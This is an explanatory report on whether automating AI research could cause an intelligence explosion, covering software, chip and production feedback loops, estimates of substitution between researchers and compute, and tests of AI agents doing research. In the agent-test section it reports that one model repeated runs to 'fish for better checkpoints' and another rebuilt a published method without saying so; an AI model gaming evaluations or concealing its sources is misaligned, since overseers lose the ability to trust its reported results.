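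An intelligence explosion requires each round of feedback to take less time than the last. Feedback alone usually produces ordinary exponential growth, as when steel is used to build steelworks or companies reinvest their profits. Another objection, that an explosion just means intelligence producing more intelligence and that more chips must make this easier, leaves out this requirement.

A better objection is that AI could use its discoveries to increase chip production. Chip growth would then no longer be steady, so the argument would not apply. This is a separate, slower feedback loop, and whether it accelerates needs its own analysis.

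Ordinary chip growth has a modest direct effect on a forecast of the next year or two. Forethought held chips fixed in its forecast of a software explosion and noted that growing compute would bring additional progress. It attributes about half of recent progress to chips, so if chips kept growing at their present rate, they would add roughly half a year's worth of progress at the recent pace each year, on top of any help they gave to research.

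### Why a chip-production loop can accelerate

Today, a company that doubles its factories also has to find twice as many people to run them. If robots did all the work of mining, construction and manufacturing, they could also build more robots. Twice as many robots and factories could then build twice as many new ones in the same time. Growth of this kind is exponential even if nobody ever has a new idea:

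growth rate of machinery = b

Here b is the amount of new machinery that each unit of machinery produces in a year, after replacing what wears out. If b is constant, the stock of machinery grows at a constant rate. But the factories make chips, the chips run AI researchers, and the researchers look for better robots and production methods. Any improvement they find raises b, so growth accelerates. Even small improvements are enough, because copying existing machinery already keeps the production loop growing steadily. In the software loop, by contrast, all the gains have to come from ideas, which get harder to find.

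*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares this with the history of human population growth. More people could farm more land and think of better ways to farm it. The population doubled from about 200 million to 400 million in the first 1,100 years of the common era. The next doublings took 660 years, 140 years, 60 years and 40 years.

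The acceleration did not last. The world's population has grown only about 30% since 2000, mainly because people have chosen to have fewer children, even though there was more food than ever. Robots would not choose to limit their numbers, but their owners or governments might. Scarce raw materials could also weaken the loop. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. That is true of most materials over the last two centuries, but it is weak evidence about a much faster expansion.

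### Forethought's odds

Forethought puts rough probabilities on whether progress would accelerate once AI had taken over all the relevant work:

| What AI has taken over | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software | about 50% |
| Chip technology alone | about 65% |
| Software and chip technology | about 75% |
| Chip production alone | about 80% |
| All three | about 90% |

These are the odds that the technology would allow acceleration. They leave out regulation, war and anything else people might do to slow AI down, and Davidson and colleagues describe the note behind these odds as rough.

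The 50% for software comes from estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's estimates include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation problem), about 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for automated problem solvers. Forethought's researchers consider 0.5 to 2 a reasonable range after allowing for scarce experiments.

For chip technology there is a longer and more encouraging record. Davidson and colleagues start from the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Recently, each doubling of everything that goes into hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar. They then make several adjustments:

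- People's thinking accounts for perhaps 60% of what goes into hardware research, and AI would multiply only that part. This lowers r from 5 to 3.
- Better chips let a developer run more AI researchers and also train cleverer ones. This might double r, to 6.
- The easiest improvements are gone, which brings r down to about 4.
- Experts think that today's chip technology is approaching its fundamental limits. Davidson and colleagues make a further reduction for this but still expect r to be comfortably above 1.

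The later adjustments are guesses. The doubling to 6 is especially doubtful because it depends on how much more useful a larger training run makes a model. Computing per dollar is also an imperfect measure of research success, because part of the fall in prices may come from making chips in larger numbers. But the conclusion would fail only if the estimate of r were very far off.

Research labour can also grow further in the chip-technology loop than in the software loop before bottlenecks stop the acceleration. In the previous section, research stopped accelerating after labour had grown 2.3-fold at ρ = −0.4, a pessimistic value from manufacturing. The same calculation for chip research, with r at 5 for all inputs and labour's share at 60%, allows labour to grow nearly 90-fold. This calculation holds the number of laboratories and test machines fixed, though a rich chip industry would surely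 buy more.

The 80% figure for chip production is based on the argument about copying machinery, and the main reason to doubt it is that resources are scarce. There is no record of a fully automated industry to check the figure against.

Forethought does not treat the loops as independent in its combined odds. If they were independent, the chance that at least one of software and chip technology had an r above 1 would be about 83%, and the chance that at least one of all three loops did would be about 97%. Forethought's odds are lower, even though the loops can accelerate progress together when none could alone, because the same facts could weaken several loops at once. For example, extra intelligence may not help much with research, or extra compute may not produce much extra intelligence.

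### How the loops add up

Davidson and colleagues combine the loops by adding their values of r. Suppose that software and chip technology each have an r of 0.6, so that neither can sustain acceleration. When research effort doubles, software efficiency grows by 0.6 of a doubling and chip quality by another 0.6. Since the two multiply, effective compute grows by 1.2 doublings. AI research labour grows with effective compute, so a doubling of effort has paid for more than the next doubling. In symbols, the condition is:

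r(software) + r(chip technology) + r(chip production) > 1

Thomas Houlden presented the rule in December 2024, as part of joint work with Davidson, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek. The four later published *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "innovation networks", in which advances in one field help research in others. Ord describes the paper's setting as one in which AI can do research as well as a person, and the growth is in the efficiency of its computation.

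A simple sum can't capture every way that fields affect each other. For example, better software might help chip designers more than it helps roboticists. The general method is to estimate how much a 1% advance in each field speeds up every other field, and arrange these numbers in a square matrix. Growth explodes if an advance comes back larger after its effects pass through all the fields, which happens when the matrix's largest eigenvalue exceeds 1. When every field helps research only by adding to effective compute, that eigenvalue is the sum of the r values.

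A field can contribute to the sum even if AI does only part of its research. If AI does a share f of the research and the inputs combine as in the Cobb-Douglas function, the field contributes f × r. In a hypothetical case, AI does all software research, with an r of 0.9, and only 5% of chip research, with an r of 5. Software alone contributes 0.9, which is below the threshold of 1. Chip research adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, which brings the total to 1.15, so progress accelerates.

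That result depends almost entirely on the assumption about bottlenecks. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, adding more AI labour to 5% of the tasks keeps speeding up chip research, if only slightly. If the tasks are complements, the other 95% hold it back. Under Tadepalli's formula from the previous section, with his value of 0.61 for σ, chip research could never go more than 14% faster, however much AI labour went into that 5%. The chip term would soon drop out of the sum, leaving software at 0.9. A forecast of explosive growth from full automation in software and very little elsewhere is therefore reliable only if it treats the remaining tasks correctly.

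The dates these models predict are even less reliable. Suppose that effective compute starts out growing tenfold a year, as it has lately, that the sum of the r values stays constant, and that nothing takes time to build. Growth then becomes infinite after about nine years if the sum is 1.05, just over three years if it is 1.15, and sixteen months if it is 1.5. Nobody can measure r to within 0.1 for even one loop. The predicted time to an explosion depends mostly on how far above 1 the modeller sets the sum and how fast progress is at the start.

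### Money and time as limits

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy, with people choosing how much to invest in chips. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, which raises output. Part of the extra output pays for more chips and for research into better chips and software. This feedback loop depends on investment, whereas the one in Forethought's argument depends mainly on AI doing research.

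Chips in GATE are a stock that wears out or becomes obsolete at 30% a year. The growth identity becomes:

growth rate of effective compute = growth rate of software + (new computing power ÷ existing computing power) − 30%

As in Shulman's argument, better software gets more out of every existing chip, while better hardware helps only through new chips. If chip factories closed, software efficiency would have to grow by about 35% a year to keep effective compute constant.

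GATE represents the difficulty of expanding the chip industry as a cost that rises steeply with speed. If x is the ratio of new computing power per year to the existing stock, scaled by a constant that sets how hard it is to expand, then the average price of new computing power rises by a factor of:

[(1 + x)^χ − 1] / (χx)

The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply the price rises, and GATE's values for it are above 2. With χ at 3 and the constant at one year, doubling the stock in a year makes new chips 2.3 times as expensive as they would be with no hurry. Quadrupling it makes them 7 times as expensive, and a tenfold increase makes them 37 times as expensive. The model therefore lets a rich enough buyer expand the stock at any speed, although a real factory takes a certain minimum time to build at any price.

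Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres. Epoch AI regards this as a puzzle, and explains much of it by the value at stake. The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that. The figure indicates how much people might want to spend, but it is a poor guide to how many chips the industry could have made. GATE lists chip-making capacity and electricity among the constraints that it does not fully capture.

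GATE's growth stays finite mainly because the model holds the general productivity of the economy constant. AI replaces labour in the model, but it does not discover better ways of making everything else. Epoch AI left out such discoveries partly because they would often produce hyperbolic growth, which heads for infinity at a finite date and which the model's method cannot handle. Chips and software also have maximum efficiencies in GATE, and waste heat limits total computing. GATE therefore cannot test whether the full loop would explode, but it can show how fast output grows when people can build AI labour. In that case, growth tends towards a high but steady rate once AI can do everything.

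Ord leaves out money and treats the quantity of chips as roughly constant, because he assumes it grows much more slowly than software efficiency. The limit in his analysis is the generation time, which is how long it takes to go once around a feedback loop. His main objection to the usual equations is that in them every improvement starts helping with the next one immediately.

Treating gains as continuous when they arrive in cycles can greatly distort the result. Suppose that the rate of improvement equals the square of ability, which starts at 1. In a continuous equation with two years as the unit of time, ability becomes infinite after two years. If the gains arrive only at the end of each two-year cycle, ability is 2 after two years, and then 6, 42 and 1,806 at two-year intervals. This is still faster than exponential growth, but ability never becomes infinite. Ord's condition for infinite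 growth therefore concerns the length of each trip around the loop. However fast the gains grow, ability can become infinite only if the trips get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, in which case even a fixed gain per trip is enough.

Ord finds it quite plausible that each trip around the loop would keep improving AI by a fixed proportion even once the trips are as short as possible. If so, progress in an explosion might start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI takes over and shortens the loops, settle into a much faster exponential rate, and then level off as AI approaches some limit. That limit could be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, well short of the limits of intelligence.

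Adding the r values shows whether progress accelerates once all the loops are running, but the loops have very different generation times. Software can go through several rounds of training before a single new fab opens. Until then, the production loop contributes almost nothing, however high its r, and progress depends on software and the chips already on order. If software's own r is above 1, there is a burst of software progress before the new fabs contribute. If it is below 1, progress slows towards the pace that ordinary chip growth supports, then picks up again when the first AI-built factories start production.

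It will be hard to tell from measured returns which of these is under way. Ord points out that neither high nor low returns over some range settle whether an explosion will follow, because that depends on how returns behave over the whole course. He suggests that governments or the industry require leading laboratories to report their generation times, which a company can at least measure.

### Who would hold power

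A takeoff that depends on chip factories involves many more people than one that happens inside a data centre. Forethought argues that this would affect who ends up with power. In a software explosion, whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms would have control. Most AI computing power and most leading developers are in the United States, so a software explosion would most likely happen there. If it were large enough, a single company could pull far ahead of everyone else. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* raises the same worry about economic and military power.

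If progress also required better chips, the companies that design and make them would gain indirect influence, and so would Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where many of them are based. If it required more chips as well, mining, construction and energy companies would matter too. Forethought expects China and the Gulf states to play a larger part in that case, because they can expand industry quickly and their regulations allow it. More generally, authoritarian governments might have an advantage over democracies. Power would be spread more widely, but some of it would go to governments that many people would not want to have it.

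A developer that wanted many more chips would probably have to put its AI to work at ASML, TSMC and many of their suppliers. Those companies and their governments would then learn how capable the AI was while they could still bargain with the developer. But some of this bargaining power would belong to a handful of firms, each able to delay everyone else, because some parts of the supply chain have very few suppliers. ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

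All of this works best if the early claim is right and a developer needs new chips before it can get far ahead. If the late claim is right, the software burst comes first, and a company whose AI had improved a thousandfold might outbid its rivals for chips, design replacements for its suppliers' products, or persuade its government to seize what it needed. In the fastest of Forethought's scenarios, the software explosion also produces technology that greatly shortens the delays in making chips, which would leave other countries and companies much less time to use their position.

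## Estimates from AI companies' spending and staffing records

Most of the forecasts above depend on σ, which measures how easily AI researchers can replace research compute. The usual figure comes from data on American factories. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, then at MIT and Yale, tried to measure σ in the AI industry itself, using the staff numbers, wages and chip prices of four companies. Theirs is the only direct estimate in a review of the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, published a year later. The reviewers consider the pair's findings inconclusive.

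### How prices can reveal σ

When one input gets cheaper relative to another, a company that watches its costs buys more of the cheap one. How far it shifts depends on how well the cheap input can do the other's work. With the constant-elasticity formula, the relationship is:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. If wages stay the same and the price of compute falls to a tenth, a company with a σ of 1 will use ten times as much compute per employee and spend the same share of its budget on compute as before. With a σ of 0.5, it will use only about three times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of the budget will shrink. With a σ of 2, it will use a hundred times as much, and compute's share will grow.

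The equation assumes that companies pick the cheapest mix for whatever amount of research they want to do. It doesn't depend on how they choose that amount or on what they spend on training and serving models.

### When an explosion is possible

Whitfill and Wu start from the moment when somebody invents an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, and they hold the number of chips fixed. The AI workforce then grows in proportion to software efficiency. In the notation used earlier, where λ allows for duplicated work, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and α is the weight of compute, growth explodes under these conditions:

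| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − α)λ > β |
| Above 1 | λ > β |

If σ is above 1, a large enough workforce can substitute for extra compute, and an explosion requires only that returns to research (λ/β) exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, those returns must still exceed 1 after being multiplied by labour's weight.

If σ is below 1, extra workers add almost nothing once research effort is close to its ceiling. Progress then slows if each idea is harder to find than the last, and accelerates if each is easier. In this second case, progress would accelerate even with a fixed team of people and a fixed stock of computers, so an explosion wouldn't require AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this case fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies of industries from agriculture to semiconductors in which steady progress has required more and more research,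 and studies of software that suggest the same.

This rule describes the long run and is only a crude guide to shorter periods. Values of 0.95 and 0.1 for σ both imply a ceiling, but with labour and compute weighted equally, the ceiling is about 500,000 times today's speed in the first case and 1.08 times in the second. The rule also assumes that chips alone determine how many experiments a company can run. If better software reduces the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduces the compute needed for AI workers, both inputs grow together and the condition is λ > β whatever the value of σ.

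### The data

The records cover OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. DeepMind's records span the most years, and DeepSeek's cover only 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each of one company in one year, although the periods they list add up to 25 years.

| Quantity | Source | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook, a business database | Counts all staff, including those outside research |
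| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); elsewhere job adverts, salary websites, visa data and news | Considerable guesswork outside the accounts |
| Price of compute | Epoch AI's figures for cloud rental, adjusted for chip speed | Guesses about which chips each company used |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by year | A year with no major model repeats the previous year's figure |
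| Research compute | One third of training compute | Comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

The last row is the weakest, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no separate figures for any company's research compute. *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to all four companies throughout the decade.

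They also assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025. This assumption is safe for most of the period but doubtful for 2024. Leaving out 2024 barely changes the results.

### Two opposite results

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, when K is raw computing power. At that value, researchers can easily substitute for compute, and a fixed number of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

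The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is the company's research compute divided by the training compute of its own models, multiplied by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The constant is 1,000 if a run a thousandth of the size of a full training run is just as informative. Its value doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays the same over time. Better algorithms don't change the number of experiments, because they make research compute and training compute more effective by the same factor. This version gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

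An invented company shows how one set of records can give both answers. Over some period its wages do not change, and the following things do:

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Price of a unit of compute | ÷ 10 |
| Staff | × 10 |
| Training compute of its best model | × 1,000 |
| Research compute, always a third of training compute | × 1,000 |

If we count the input as raw compute, its price fell by a factor of ten, and the company now uses a hundred times as much of it per employee. A hundred is ten squared, so σ is 2.

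If the input is measured in experiments, its price has risen a hundredfold, because a near-frontier experiment now needs a thousand times as much compute and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much. The company can run as many experiments as before but has ten times the staff, so experiments per employee have fallen to a tenth. A hundredfold price rise that cuts use per employee tenfold gives a σ of 0.5. If the staff had not grown, σ would have been 3 measured in compute and 0 measured in experiments, close to the pair of estimates that Whitfill and Wu found.

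Both estimates use the same company budget, in which spending on compute rose a hundredfold and spending on wages tenfold, so compute's share rose. An input's rising share suggests that it is a substitute for the other input if its price is falling, and a complement if its price is rising. The estimates disagree only because frontier models grew faster than compute got cheaper, which made experiments more expensive. If the models had grown more slowly, experiments would have become cheaper too, and both estimates would have been above 1.

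### How much the estimates can bear

Treating research compute as a fixed third of training compute matters more than its place in a list of caveats suggests. It makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, which Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote. It also changes what the second regression measures. That regression explains research compute per employee while controlling for training compute, so with research compute fixed at a third of training compute, only the number of staff is left to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows that, at a given scale of training, companies did not employ fewer people when compute was cheap relative to wages, but it doesn't measure how many experiments they ran. The regression's ability to account for 98% of the variation in the data is unimpressive because training compute is on both sides of the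 equation.

Whitfill and Wu see points in favour of each version. The first has somewhat better data, but they argue that if raw compute were the right measure, controlling for training compute should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. This would be a fair test with independent figures for research compute. Here, though, the control measures the same thing as the outcome, so adding it would pull the estimate towards zero even if raw compute were the right measure.

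In the first version, σ falls from 2.58 to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and with a standard error of 0.67 it could easily be 1 or less. Another check accounts for better algorithms, which let a company get more out of each unit of compute and so lower its effective price below the rental price. The same rise in compute per employee is then a response to a much larger fall in price, and σ drops to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar throughout, but this estimate is below 1, the threshold that is decisive in their own theory, though its margin of error extends above 1. An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is inside the range that Forethought's Tom Davidson had picked on intuition. The match doesn't confirm his range, because the estimate shares all the other weaknesses of the data.

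The sample has only 27 observations, and they are not independent. In all four companies, compute got cheaper and models got bigger year after year, and almost any two quantities that change steadily for a decade will appear to be related. The standard errors allow for similarities within each company, but that correction is unreliable with only four companies.

Companies also choose staff and compute together, and the same events can affect both prices and those choices. Suppose researchers learn to make better use of large numbers of chips. The researchers become more valuable, so their wages rise, and each of them uses more compute, so compute per employee rises too. In the regression, this would look like substitution. To guard against this, Whitfill and Wu replaced the price ratio with the part predicted by local wages for skilled workers, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. The check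 covers wages, but most of the movement in the ratio came from the price of compute. Local wages still predict the ratio very well, probably because both were rising, which brings back the problem of shared trends.

The assumption that companies buy the cheapest mix is also doubtful. An AI company with new money can rent chips faster than it can find good researchers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, while Cunningham and colleagues put growth in staff at leading companies at two- to threefold. Some of the rise in compute per employee may therefore reflect slow hiring, which would make σ look too high. A chip shortage has the opposite effect, because a company that cannot get all the chips it wants at the posted price has less compute per employee than it would choose.

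### Where research computing goes

Better figures for research compute have appeared since. The report behind the fixed third said that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute. According to Epoch AI, the $1 billion was an accounting charge that spread research spending over several years, and actual research spending in 2024 may have been about $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it divided its spending between training and research, so Epoch AI combines them into $5 billion for research and development. It estimates that the final training runs for released models, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost only about $500 million, so most of what OpenAI called training spending must have gone to something other than those runs.

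Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared those accounts with the estimated cost of the models that each company released about three months later, and found the same pattern as at OpenAI.

| Company | Research and development compute | Share for final runs | Other spending per $1 of final runs |
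|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Using the fixed ratio of one third would put 33 cents in the last column. Whitfill and Wu probably understated research compute by a factor of ten or more, because they applied a ratio for OpenAI's total training spending to estimates that cover little more than the final training runs.

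The new figures are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, whose training cost Denain and Wu could place only between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share is about 12%. The figures are also based on spending, while the study's are based on the number of calculations. The two measures can differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, as jobs fail and researchers stop to find out why. But even if experiments used chips half as efficiently, OpenAI would still have done nearly five times as much computing outside its final runs as in them.

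An error of this size need not affect σ. If research compute was always ten times what Whitfill and Wu assumed, the constant in the equation absorbs the difference, and separate constants for each company absorb differences between companies. A change over the years in the ratio of research compute to training compute would be much more serious. Suppose that in the invented company above, this ratio fell from ten to one over the period. Research compute would then have grown a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and both methods would give a σ of exactly 1. If the ratio had risen tenfold instead, they would give 3 and 0. The assumption that the ratio stayed constant remains untested, because the figures for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai cover about a year each.

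Besides experiments, the spending outside final runs covers generating training data, training models that the company never releases and, lately, running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anyone who extends the study past 2024 will find that this spending includes both labour and experiments, and no company publishes the split.

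The accounts are more useful for estimating α, the weight of compute in research, because that takes only one year's budget. Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* reports that OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024. Epoch AI's figure of $5 billion for compute would be 64% of that. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending implies that compute made up 75% of MiniMax's combined spending on research compute and staff, and 72% of Z.ai's. All three shares are close to the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used. If σ is exactly 1, increasing the weight from two thirds to 75% would raise the returns to research needed for an explosion from 3 to 4.

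The accounts also give some evidence of who gets less computing than they want when chips are scarce. Anthropic says in the filing for its share sale that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it could supply. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, while at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. At OpenAI, the share going to research and development fell from nearly three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to about half of compute in 2025, the latter being an estimate from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At Anthropic, at least, customers seem to have borne much of the shortage. This is consistent with its researchers always being able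 to use more compute, but it does not show how well extra researchers would have done without extra compute.

### Asking the managers

An experiment could provide stronger evidence than company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute. They also suggest a cheaper version that varies the amount of AI labour while the human team stays the same. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

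The survey would have trouble distinguishing the disputed values of σ, because no manager can tell apart the gains they imply. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58, 41% if it is 1, and 38% if it is 0.71, roughly the value from manufacturing. A σ near zero would be easier to detect, because at 0.1 the gain is only 8%. A survey could therefore test the claim that researchers are useless without more near-frontier experiments, but distinguishing milder bottlenecks would take an experiment that changed the ratio of labour to compute by far more than a factor of two.

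## Experiments and company reports on what holds back AI research

A laboratory with plenty of AI workers could still be short of chips to test their ideas. Or its AI workers might not be skilled enough to have good ideas, or might have to wait for people to check their work. The randomised trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose would help to tell these limits apart. Until somebody runs it, the evidence comes from less direct tests, companies' reports about themselves, and researchers' answers to questions.

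### How much software progress came from bigger computers

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of language models and estimated that training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible for that gain by removing them.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones, including the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the method of encoding word order. For each replacement, they measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components made less than a twofold difference. They also compared the Transformer with the LSTM, a leading design before 2017. At small scale,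 all the changes they tested made a combined difference of 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for inventions they had not tested, such as better training data, still left the total below 100-fold.

They then trained models of different sizes to see whether the gains grew with scale. The gains from the newer components hardly changed, but the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widened. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

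A second change also mattered more at larger scale. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in their training budget on a bigger model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and its training data should grow at the same rate. Following the older advice made training only slightly less efficient on small budgets, but the loss grew with the budget. The table shows the gains Gundlach and colleagues estimated by extending these trends to the training budgets of 2023.

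| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All of these | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

So 88% of the explained progress came from two changes whose value depends on scale. A developer that switched to Transformers in 2017 gained about 77-fold in efficiency at the budgets of the time. The advantage grew as budgets grew, without further discoveries. Records of efficiency count this growth as software progress, but it required more chips.

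If the number of chips stopped growing, the largest training runs would eventually stop growing too, and the part of software progress that comes from scale would end. Forecasts that assume software would keep improving at its historical rate with a fixed number of chips are therefore too optimistic. The size of the error depends on how much of the recent rate comes from scale. One of Tadepalli's inputs is an estimate that efficiency rose 2.6-fold over eleven years, which matches the third row of the table. In his model, gains that slow could not sustain an intelligence explosion.

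But the number of chips would be fixed at a very high level. A laboratory with today's training budgets would immediately get the full benefit of another invention like the Transformer, though it would not get the extra value that old inventions gain as budgets rise. It is less clear whether AI researchers could recognise such an invention without a long series of very large experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method that works well at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, or even worse than the existing method. The two changes they studied give conflicting evidence on this. Kaplan and colleagues got their advice wrong partly because their experiments were small. But Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's lead growing in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, because they compared trends across several sizes instead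 of results at one size. AI researchers who did the same might find many improvements with little compute, though they would still have to trust that the trends continue at larger scales.

The 2023 figures depend on a very long extrapolation of this kind, so a small error in the slope would change them greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference in slopes 25% larger or smaller, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Ho's total is 6.5 times Gundlach's, and better data or many small inventions might explain the gap. Gundlach's estimates also stop at 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from how well it did.

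### Agents with experiments to spend

A more direct way to find out whether chips are the limit is to give AI agents a reasonable supply of computing power and see what they do with it. Epoch AI did this in October 2026. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), two models had to invent a better way of refining a language model after its main training. People had recently published such a method in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The usual methods give the model being trained one score per attempt at a problem. The new method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, so the model gets much more information from each mistake.

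The two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had never seen that paper and had no internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 3,000 hours, at a cost of thousands of dollars. Owen and Bye measured each model's improvement over a strong existing method as a share of the human method's improvement.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35% on a generous count, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for that lowered the figure to 15%. It seems to have copied methods it already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

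A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation for these results. Both models used some of their computing power to repeat nearly identical training runs, so that chance variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Researchers who had promising ideas but could run only a few experiments would not have used those experiments on repeats.

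Owen and Bye also tested models that had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of the published method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Fable 5 did not match the original result even when given the paper's text. So the models had trouble implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

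This experiment tested only one invention, and AI may find some inventions more easily than others. A much larger budget might also have let an unskilled researcher find a good method by trial and error. Skill and chips can partly replace each other, so the result identifies skill as the limit only for these models and roughly this budget.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a less clearly defined task than Epoch AI's, which gave them a score to improve. The agents had to answer a research question well enough for a leading AI conference. The study used two questions from papers that had been submitted to such a conference but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect that new tabular data differs from the data a model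 was built for. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance of GPU time. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those of the human authors. Their judgement was much weaker. They dismissed promising ideas after small tests on unsuitable data, then wrote long papers about why nothing had worked. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers repeatedly judged the drafts inadequate, and the agents mostly responded by adding qualifications.

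Each agent spent less than half of the $3,000. The human reviewers criticised the choice of experiments and the reasoning, and Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or computing power would have changed the outcome much. In a repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up the $3,000 in just over two days and had little left by the time it reached larger experiments and writing. But this money paid for running the agent, which belongs with labour in the growth models, and its paper had most of the same faults.

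Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited what the model could do in frontier AI research. This limit may also have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

AI agents do better when the goal is precise. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open AI models, gave an agent 11,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to find the best mixture of training data for a model that handles images and text. The agent's mixture scored 62.8%. The company's staff had used more than 200,000 hours on the same type of chip, and their best mixture scored 58.8%. This is weaker evidence that better research can replace computing power than it appears, because the agent could build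 on what the staff had already learned, and the staff's total includes tests of other datasets.

The AI company Prime Intellect found large differences between models working on the same research task, which again had a score to improve. Some models chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. This suggests that skill affects how much a laboratory gets out of its chips, though no model produced a fundamentally new method.

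All these agents were weaker researchers than those in forecasts of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI's research skill reached expert level, one leading developer's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. A shortage of experiments might severely limit a million agents with excellent judgement even if it has no effect on one with poor judgement. The tests therefore do little to settle the early claim. A more informative test would give models that can already do the task different numbers of GPU-hours and measure how quickly their results worsen with fewer hours.

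### Work that waits for people

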